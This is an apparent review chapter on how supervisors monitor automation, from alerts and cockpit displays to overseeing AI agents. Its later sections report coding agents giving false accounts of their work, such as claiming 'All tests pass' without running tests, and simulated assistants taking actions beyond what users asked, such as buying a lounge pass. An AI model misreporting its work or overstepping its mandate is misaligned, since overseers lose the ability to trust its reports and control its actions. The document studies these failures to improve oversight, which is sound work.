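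The approach is also hard to test as a whole because designers apply it in different ways, as McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found in their review of its applications. One display may succeed because of a feature that other ecological displays lack. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, by researchers who use the approach, acknowledges that their work and others' has raised several usability concerns.

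Showing people a limit may also change how close they go to it. Both air traffic tools in the Delft study showed the limits of safe action, but controllers left smaller safety margins with one than with the other. People can therefore treat a limit on a screen as a target as well as a warning, depending on how the designer draws it.

### When a sensor is wrong

A display that shows how readings relate to each other depends more on accurate sensors than a display of single readings does. Suppose the tank has no leak, but 75 litres flow out each minute while the outflow meter is stuck at 50. The tank loses 15 litres a minute, and the display looks the same as it would with a leak of 25 litres a minute.

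The supervisor needs more information to tell a faulty meter from a leak. If a second outflow meter reads 75, the first is probably wrong, but if the second also reads 50, she should look for a leak. Coherence has the same weakness in Mosier's cockpit, where a pilot who sees two readings conflict knows that something is wrong but not which reading to believe.

Small errors also add up. Suppose each flow meter has a typical error of 2 litres a minute and the measured change in volume has a typical error of 3. If these errors are independent, the gap between expected and actual change has a typical error of √(2² + 2² + 3²), or about 4.1 litres a minute. A leak of 4 litres a minute would shift the picture no more than these errors typically do. A designer could reduce the fluctuations by averaging the readings over several minutes, but the supervisor would then take longer to see a sudden leak.

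Early tests of ecological displays assumed that all the necessary data were available and reliable. Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, examined what happens when data are missing or unreliable. In another experiment, people used either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments to diagnose failures in a plant that had either plenty of sensors or barely enough.

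People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and plenty of sensors. When there were barely enough sensors, performance fell much more with the ecological display than with the conventional diagram. People then did slightly worse with the ecological display, but that difference was not statistically significant. A plant that buys an ecological display without the sensors to support it may therefore gain nothing.

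One likely reason is that a single bad reading can distort several shapes on an ecological display but only one number on a conventional display. The designer can limit the damage by printing each raw reading beside the shape drawn from it and marking values that the computer has estimated instead of measured.

### Patterson's case for intuition

Robert Patterson, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, approached the question from the opposite side to Mosier, arguing in 2017 that models of how people work with automation neglect intuition. He mainly criticised an influential model by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can use it to decide how far to automate each stage. He reviewed research on reasoning and concluded that people mostly judge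 intuitively, so a model built around deliberate steps misses much of what they do.

*Intuitive Cognition* (2017), by Patterson and Robert Eggleston, tries to explain why intuition can work well. It starts from the recognition-primed decision model, in which experienced people recognise a type of situation and so know what to do.

Patterson's conclusion is about how often people use intuition, not how accurate it is. People can keep using a method that usually fails, as most of Schoppek's students did. But if Patterson is right, Mosier's warning becomes more urgent and her remedy less promising, because pilots will often go by a quick impression whatever the designer intends. A display that gives a wrong quick impression is therefore dangerous, and one that works only when pilots stop to analyse it will often fail.

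Mosier might reply that pilots do analyse when they have a reason to. The pilots in her experiment checked more information when their instruments disagreed, which suggests that designers should make disagreements obvious, as ecological displays try to do.

Pilots may also miss a conflict for reasons that have little to do with how any one of them thinks. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a field survey of times when automation surprised pilots. It compared a model based on individual thinking with one in which people make sense of events together with their colleagues and equipment, and the data fitted the second model well. The Strasbourg crew would be a good example of that model, since the two pilots had to notice the conflict together but barely spoke to each other.

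### Two kinds of picture

Part of the disagreement arises because "pictorial" covers displays that do opposite things. The flight director's centred bars reduced a complicated situation to a sign that the aircraft was following the director's command, and a supervisor could not use them to check that command. The tank display draws the separate quantities and the relation between them, so a supervisor can use it to find a leak. The two displays look alike on Hammond's list, but Mosier's criticism holds only for pictures that hide the relations a person needs to check.

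Whether people can check coherence without analysis is still disputed. For physical relations such as the balance of water in a tank, Vicente and Rasmussen, who argue that they can, have the better case, provided the sensors are good enough. Modes are harder to check this way, because no law of nature determines which mode a pilot meant to select. An angle of 3.3 degrees and a speed of 3,300 feet a minute are both valid commands, so a computer that receives only the command has no violated constraint to display.

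The computer can draw the path that a command will produce. A side view of the approach would have shown the intended path leading to the runway and, if the computer had a map of the ground, the selected path hitting the mountain in less than a minute. The pilots would not have needed to remember the mode or decode the digits. They would still have needed to look at the side view, so the best place for it would have been directly below the map they were already watching.

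## Alerts that replace the evidence behind them

The pilots near Strasbourg could have heard a spoken alert about the rising ground without looking at a display, as a side view of the approach would have required. Alerts, which include alarms and warnings, are signals that a system issues when its rule or model classifies a situation as needing attention. A supervisor who receives an alert learns the computer's conclusion but not necessarily its context, meaning the readings, history and circumstances that led to the alert or that she needs to judge it.

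### Why supervisors need alerts

Nobody can watch everything, and even a fairly poor alert can find more faults than an unaided person with other work to do. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, gave 65 students a flight simulation in which they kept a cursor on a target, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four engine gauges for faults. There were 16 faults in each of three ten-minute blocks. One group had no alert. The other four groups had alerts that missed some faults but never went off falsely:

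| Faults the alert caught | Faults found by student and alert together | Faults the student found among those the alert missed |
|---|---|---|
| no alert | 73% | 73% |
| 69% | 91% | 70% |
| 75% | 92% | 70% |
| 88% | 93% | 46% |
| 94% | 96% | 33% |

The last column follows from the other two if students acted on every alert. Students with the best alert seem to have found only a third of the faults it missed, but that figure is based on just 39 faults across the whole group. They still did better overall than students without an alert because the alert missed so few faults.

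The students with the least reliable alert became worse at keeping the cursor on target, and eye tracking showed that they spent more and more time looking at the gauges, much like those without an alert. An alert therefore frees a supervisor's attention only if she can also trust that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

### Four situations, one red light

In the chemical plant, a red light comes on when the vessel reaches 80 °C. Each of these situations produces the same light:

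| Context | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 80.2 °C, up 3 degrees in ten minutes | a failing pump | act at once |
| 80.2 °C, steady for an hour | a hot day | keep watching |
| 80.2 °C, down from 83 °C | the supervisor has already opened the cooling valve | wait |
| 80.2 °C, while a second thermometer shows 72 °C | a faulty sensor | check the sensor |

The light doesn't show the direction of change, the cause or any doubt about the measurement. It also doesn't show how high the temperature is, since it would look the same at 84.9 °C. Some of this information is left out deliberately, because a supervisor with many vessels cannot read every figure. The omission does harm when she has only the light, or when the figures behind it take too long to find.

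Hammond's list of task features does little to predict how the supervisor will respond to the light. The light is a single cue with two values, and she has a rule for it. These features should favour analysis, but with only one cue she has nothing to compare, and she can follow the rule without thinking about it. Rasmussen's rule-based behaviour describes this better than either intuition or analysis.

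### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a computer checks pumps for a fault that is present in 1 case in 1,000. Its alert catches 95 per cent of the faults and goes off in 5 per cent of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or about 2 per cent, are real. The alert distinguishes faults from normal cases well, but there are so many normal cases that the 5 per cent that trigger it far outnumber the faults. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since only about 1 in 19,000 cases without an alert has a fault.

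The proportion of real alerts depends on where people use the system. If its maker tested it on equal numbers of faulty and healthy pumps, 95 per cent of the alerts would be real. A supervisor who had read the maker's results would be unprepared for a plant where 98 per cent of the alerts are false.

One further reading can greatly change the probability of a fault. Suppose strong vibration is 50 times as likely in a faulty pump as in a healthy one. Before the supervisor looks at the vibration, the odds of a fault are 95 to 4,995, or about 1 to 53. If she finds strong vibration, the odds become about 50 to 53, a probability of about 49 per cent.

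The calculation works only if the vibration adds new information. If the computer issued the alert because of the vibration, looking at the same reading again adds nothing. Weak vibration also doesn't prove that a pump is healthy. If only half of the faulty pumps vibrate strongly, a supervisor who dismisses every alert without strong vibration will dismiss half of the real ones.

A designer can reduce false alerts by making the computer require stronger evidence, but it will then miss more faults. If the computer's measurements follow bell curves, a stricter alert threshold that cuts false alerts from 5 to 0.5 per cent of normal cases also cuts the share of faults caught from 95 to 76 per cent. If about one case in 1,000 is a fault, about 13 per cent of alerts would then be real.

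Ignoring alerts may be a mistake even when 98 per cent of them are false. A supervisor who cannot check them should act on every one if a missed fault is more than about 53 times as bad as an unnecessary response. This is why people leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even though most such alarms are false.

False alerts cause problems even when people handle them correctly. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) includes a survey of 26 air traffic controllers about false alerts that aircraft were getting too close together. Nineteen said the alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic.

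### What people do when they can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people that compared alerts with and without access to the raw readings. Participants calculated orders of chemicals while an alert system inspected containers of the finished product. They could let each container pass or send it for rework. The system always caught 80 per cent of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of alerts that were correct, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, by changing only how many containers were bad.

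The participants practised with the system and then saw its true record, so they knew how often it was right. In the first experiment they could not check an alert. In the second they could open an image that always showed whether the container was bad, which took about eight seconds and stopped them from working on the orders. The fourth experiment added another task. The most common responses were:

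| Real alerts | No readings | Readings available | Readings available, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | ignore | check | ignore |
| 3 in 10 | mixed | check | check |
| 5 in 10 | mixed | check | check |
| 7 in 10 | act | check | act |
| 9 in 10 | act | act | act |

Without the readings, 16 of the 35 people whose alerts were real half the time or less ignored more than 90 per cent of them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring the alerts was sensible here, because participants lost as many points for missing a bad container as for reworking a good one. Another 16 people acted on some alerts and ignored the rest, which was a worse strategy. If 3 alerts in 10 are real, someone who acts on a random 3 in 10 will be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for someone who ignores them all.

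When people could check the evidence behind the alerts, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. People whose alerts were real only 1 time in 10 made the correct decision on 98 per cent of alerts. Those whose alerts were real 7 times in 10 were correct on only 82 per cent, because they more often trusted the alert without checking.

This accuracy took time. When 1 alert in 10 is real, the system flags about 42 of every 100 containers, and only 4 of those are bad. Checking all 42 takes more than five minutes. People whose alerts were real half the time or less completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

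The participants also treated equal risks differently. Most accepted a 10 per cent risk of reworking a good container when 9 alerts in 10 were real, but when only 1 in 10 was real, they would not accept a 10 per cent risk of missing a bad container, although the penalty for either error was the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to tolerate being wrong after following an alert than after ignoring one. The students were also playing the role of chemical plant operators, and in a real plant missing a fault is usually worse than reworking a good container.

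In the third experiment, the researchers made each check take nearly twice as long. This hardly changed the pattern, but the extra task changed it much more. A designer who wants supervisors to check alerts should therefore consider how much other work they have as well as how many clicks a check takes. The experiments probably overstate the benefit of checking because the image was always right, while a real supervisor who checks an alert often finds another uncertain reading.

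Some alerts, such as those from a remote smoke detector, give the supervisor nothing to check. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every such alert when a missed fault would be disastrous, as airline pilots must with their collision-avoidance system. This removes the supervisor's judgement from the decision, which is reasonable if she has no information that the computer lacks.

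### Alerts that state a likelihood

In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed likelihood alerts as a compromise between a bare alert and the full readings. These alerts had several grades to show how probable a problem was. The grades restore some of the information about uncertainty, but not about cause or direction. The 1988 experiment had only four participants and found a benefit only when the workload was high.

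Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested the idea on 60 people with a similar container task. Half had a single red alert. For the others, the system turned most of the same alerts amber, meaning that a container was possibly bad, and kept red for the 16 strongest, of which 14 were real:

| Response | Single red alert | Graded, red | Graded, amber |
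|---|---|---|---|
| No readings: acted on it | about two thirds | 99% | 31% |
| Readings available: checked it | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Readings available: acted without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |

The grades helped people decide where to spend their time. People who had no readings to check made fewer wrong decisions with graded alerts. Those who could check were about equally accurate with either system, but the graded alerts left them more time for their other task. When people had no readings, the cry-wolf effect persisted but shifted to the amber alerts, where ignoring one was less likely to mean missing a bad container.

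A later experiment in Manzey's laboratory suggests that a stricter single alert may do even better. About 60 people, who could not check the readings, worked with one of four systems. One system had a single alert that went off readily, flagging about 28 of every 30 bad containers but also giving 37 false alerts. Another had a stricter single alert, which flagged about 22 and gave 10 false alerts. People with the stricter alert acted on it every time, so they missed only the eight or so bad containers it had not flagged. People with the readier alert ignored it so often that they missed more.

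The other two systems had three and four levels, including silence. With four levels, most people treated the lowest grade of alert as silence, and half treated the middle grade like the highest. In effect, they turned a graded system into a strict single alert. A designer may still prefer the grades, because investigators can more easily blame a designer for a fault the system failed to flag than for one a supervisor ignored.

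The advantage of grading alerts by likelihood also depends on the setting. In a dissertation on cockpit displays of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that lowering the threshold for alerts harmed people's other work and that grading the alerts did not make up for it. An amber alert still interrupts a pilot, even if she decides within a second that it can wait.

### Automation bias

Supervisors can err by following alerts blindly as well as by ignoring them. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for errors people make when they treat automated signals as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and weighing information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Researchers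 now also apply the term to people who work with AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a case study of Tesla.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and press other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. For half of the students, a computer announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and recommended the wrong response to 6 others. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

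Of the six events the computer did not flag, students with its help missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with help also followed an average of 3.92 of the computer's six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

They estimated that the computer announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so overrating it was not the reason they did this. One likely explanation is that the moving target needed constant attention, so they looked at the gauges mainly when the computer prompted them. People can rely on an aid to direct their attention even when they say they distrust it.

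Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented these results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the computer's help responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to 84. The help added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the computer was right, and caused at most about 6 extra errors on the other 12. It would therefore have done more harm than good only if each of those errors was about twice as harmful as an ordinary one, though in a cockpit some of them could be far more harmful than that.

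### Remembering signs that never appeared

Mosier and colleagues put experienced airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments showed no fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, although they later said that such a message was not enough by itself. The magazine also describes a test in which 75 per cent of crews with an automated checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper one.

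Pilots justified shutting down the engine by citing several other signs of fire, which they remembered but the simulator had never shown. Mosier later called these phantom memories and attributed them to a tendency to see what one expects to see. Shutting down the engine may have been reasonable even if the message was probably false, because an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire could be disastrous, but pilots did not give this reason.

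The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake when they wrongly remembered the aircraft as descending. In both cases it is hard to tell when the false memory formed. If pilots believed at the time that they had seen the other signs, they would have felt no need to check, but if they filled in the signs later while explaining themselves, only their account was affected. A researcher could test this by stopping the simulator just after the message and asking which signs the pilot had seen. Accident investigators need a recording of what was on the screen, because honest witnesses may remember evidence that was not there.

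Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. A third factor, such as conscientiousness, may therefore make some pilots both feel accountable and check more.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), also based on evidence from people who felt accountable. Better evidence comes from a later experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. These students made fewer errors of both kinds. Airline pilots already answer for their decisions, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little for them.

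Adding a second person does not reliably prevent these errors. When the same researchers tested crews of two, the crews made about as many errors as people working alone. Each member can see the same alert and assume that the other has checked it.

### Three Mile Island

A light misled the operators at Three Mile Island because it showed the command sent to the relief valve, not the valve's position. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described a temperature reading from the pipe beyond the valve that the operators could have used to check the light. The plant's emergency procedure listed a temperature above 93 °C there as a sign that the valve was open.

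The operators saw this reading but dismissed it because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and they were used to temperatures of around 92 °C. The shift supervisor remembered seeing about 110 °C during the accident, and the recorded temperature reached 141 °C. A high reading had become nearly as likely with the valve closed as with it open, so it no longer seemed to indicate an open valve. A graph of the past week might have shown that this reading was far above even the leaky valve's usual range.

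Other evidence was harder to reach. Water escaping through the valve ran into a drain tank and raised its temperature and pressure, but the tank's gauges were behind the main control panel. More than 100 alerts went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alerts fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed.

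The accident therefore gives little support for simply showing operators more evidence. One prominent reading was wrong, the operators had learned from experience to discount another that was useful, and there were too many alerts to sort. A light connected to the valve itself would have fixed the first problem. For the other two, the operators needed to see what was normal for the pipe and which alerts mattered.

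### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its speed. The autopilot disconnected and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

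According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated the angle of the airflow as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and they could not issue the warning without a valid angle. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning came back.

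For part of the fall, the alert thus worked backwards, stopping when the situation was at its worst and returning when the co-pilot began to correct it. Silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers could not determine whether it was, and the pilots had no signal to distinguish the two. They also had no instrument that showed the angle of attack itself.

The misleading silence cannot explain the whole accident, because the crew had not responded to the first 54 seconds of the warning either. The cockpit recording contains no remark from them about a stall. They may not have noticed the warning amid everything else that was happening, or may not have believed it because their speed readings had just failed. The flight director, whose centred bars had reassured the pilots near Strasbourg, also briefly indicated that this crew should raise the nose.

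The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display and review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. The display would have given the pilots a reason to believe the warning and a reading to check after it stopped. A separate "stall warning unavailable" signal would cost less to add, but a crew that had already missed or disbelieved the warning might not have understood it.

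### Hospital alerts

Doctors see alerts many times a day, so hospitals can count how often doctors reject them. In a study published in 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts about outpatient prescriptions and found that prescribers overrode 53 per cent of them. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. They approved of 92 per cent of the overrides of allergy alerts, but only 12 per cent of the overrides of alerts about adjusting a drug for patients with poor kidney function.

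An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. A doctor may override an allergy alert because they know the patient has taken the drug before without harm, information the computer lacks. But a doctor who overrides a kidney alert may have stopped reading alerts because so many others were useless. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides equally would discourage some good decisions along with the bad ones.

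Warning scores combine many readings into one number and issue an alert when it passes a limit. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan from 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The score passed the alert limit in 6,971 stays, including 843 of the stays with sepsis. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from about 7 per cent to 12 per cent, and the score failed to issue an alert in time for two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

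Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also in Michigan, reported in 2024 how often the score ranked a patient with sepsis above one without, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. The score did so 87 per cent of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 per cent when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

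Much of the score's apparent accuracy may therefore have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then receives a sepsis alert may take it as independent support for her suspicion, even though the alert is partly based on her own order. She could avoid counting the same evidence twice if the alert listed the readings and orders that raised the score, with the time of each.

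## Helping people examine what an AI system reports

A sepsis alert could list the few readings and orders behind it. An AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions on its own to complete a whole task, may search files, change them and run commands dozens of times before reporting that it has fixed a bug. Other AI systems give a score, a recommendation with an explanation, or a request for approval. The supervisor can often open the evidence, but reading it may take longer than doing the task herself.

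### A report written by the system it describes

Engineers decide in advance what a gauge will show, whereas an AI agent writes a new report each time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with logs of their actions from 5,851 real software development sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

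That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover no more than 7 per cent of 59 actions, even if one of them was "I edited all ten files". Individual cases are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported sending its changes to a shared copy of the code, but its log contained no command to do so. A supervisor could not have found either problem by reading the report.

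Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The measure itself produces part of this result. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, its log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that agents' reports understate changes of plan.

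Hammond expected people to look for patterns when information arrives as a story, and a short account of what an agent did is a story. The supervisor can easily check whether it sounds like how a competent programmer would work, and it usually does. The agent's log lists exact entries in sequence, which should favour analysis, but only if the supervisor is willing to read it.

### Answering before the AI does

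One way to encourage analysis is to interrupt quick judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this online with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for something that tasted similar but had less. A simulated AI recommended replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

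In two versions, people saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Three others made them do something first: give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the recommendation. The researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Forcing measures |
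|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing measures reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent, and did not differ significantly from one another. But people without any AI still did far better on the meals for which the AI's recommendations were wrong.

The measures raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong but by only 1 point overall, so they must have lowered it by roughly 5 points on the meals the AI got right. They are therefore most useful where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

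Buçinca and colleagues expected the measures to make people analyse the explanations, but accuracy alone cannot show that they did. Someone who answers before seeing the AI's answer forms her first impression without its influence, and a disagreement then prompts her to look again. This can help even when her first answer is intuitive. The mistakes in this experiment were also unusually easy to check, because the missing ingredient was visible in the picture.

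People rated the forcing measures as more complex than the immediate recommendations (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not like them significantly less. Those who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who kept only popular features might remove the useful ones.

The measures helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others. On meals where the AI was wrong, the first group's share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The other group's share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the gap appeared only when they also had to choose the best replacement.

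### Questions about an AI's plan

Later work extends the idea to longer AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, and another had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

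People who had to identify an assumption accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They accepted significantly fewer than people asked the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than people asked no question, which is the comparison a designer most needs. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the assumption question was the most effective at reducing overreliance.

Their regression seems to contradict even this, because it shows the assumption question more than halving the odds of correct feedback compared with no question. The most likely explanation is that the regression predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. It reverses the order of all four groups in the raw results, and it makes the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. If so, the regression supports the assumption question.

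The assumption question may also have worked by giving a hint. People could choose from possible assumptions that an AI model had written for each step, whereas the what-if questions came from a template. Someone who reads that the plan assumes all the reviews are equally reliable learns where to look, even if she gives the question little thought.

Neither question measurably increased the mental load of the tasks. People found the what-if question more helpful, although the group that received it had the lowest accuracy in the raw results.

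### Explanations that help and explanations that reassure

Explanations are meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes, but Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. Their own experiment cannot show whether explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice, because every recommendation participants saw came with an explanation.

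Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked more closely at how people use the evidence. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, on an agent that finds information by operating a web browser. In the first study, the interface listed every step the agent took, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had not found the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it instead. Only half of the people affected noticed the estimate.

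The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. One was a flowchart of its steps, another was a text with links to the evidence, and the last was a checklist of the task's requirements with the assumptions the agent had made. For the third study, the researchers added an improved checklist to the full record, linked each item to the relevant step, and compared this with the full record alone. Results for the agent's wrong answers were:

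| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Second study: flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Second study: text with links | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Second study: checklist | 65% | 9.0 minutes |
| Third study: full record | 54% | 4.4 minutes |
| Third study: full record and checklist | 54% | 3.9 minutes |

The differences in the second study may come from the tasks, because each summary had its own set of tasks. The third study balanced the tasks, and its published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The checklist saved them about half a minute. It also made them more confident when they missed an error (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

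One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The tick looked like a second piece of evidence but repeated the error in the answer.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable or that they could see supporting evidence. Some who caught errors had used the list of assumptions. For example, a supervisor who reads that the agent assumed her family lives outside Washington State knows whether that is true. An explanation therefore seems most likely to reduce mistaken agreement when it gives the supervisor something to check against her own knowledge or an outside source, and more likely to increase it when it only retells the agent's steps in a sensible order.

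People in the third study did not catch more errors when checking was quicker, perhaps because they used the time saved to finish sooner. They also had nothing else to do, and some said they would not check so carefully in everyday life. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments with alerts, having another task to do discouraged checking much more than making the check longer did. An interface that saves half a minute may therefore matter more to a busy supervisor than it did to people in the study, but she may just glance at the ticks and move on.

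### When the tests pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

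They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include repairing the code, so the difference does not show that another five minutes of checking would have caught the rest.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their ratings of confidence. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have led them to believe they had been more thorough.

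When people caught a defect, they also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading the code. The share was 62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when they missed the defect. A company that measured supervision by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward people who miss defects.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and catch rates for different defects ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the finding needs repeating with more people.

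Catch rates rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three. Between the two sets, participants saw how their first solutions had done. Learning about their misses may have helped, but everyone received the same feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

### Asking for permission

An agent can also stop and ask before it acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

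One group had to approve every action. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to the person, including all seven that went too far. The last group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each:

| | Approve everything | AI model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
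| Approval prompts | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" 81 per cent of the time. When prompted, they approved 67 per cent of the excess actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. This is partly because cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but that cannot explain why the rule-writers blocked fewer excess actions in total. Perhaps writing rules made people feel already protected.

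Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted every action outside the assigned task as excessive, even an unrequested call to confirm a traveller's flight. Nearly everyone approved that call, and a traveller may be glad of it. Yan also added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Designers worry that people who see many prompts will stop reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Yan's results show no sign of it, since the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of excess actions. But people in that group made 18 decisions in under two and a half minutes, and someone who uses an agent at work may face that many every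 day for months.

Watching an agent live creates different problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate their choices. Supervising made them less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but also less aware that it was there. Eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

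### What supervisors say they need

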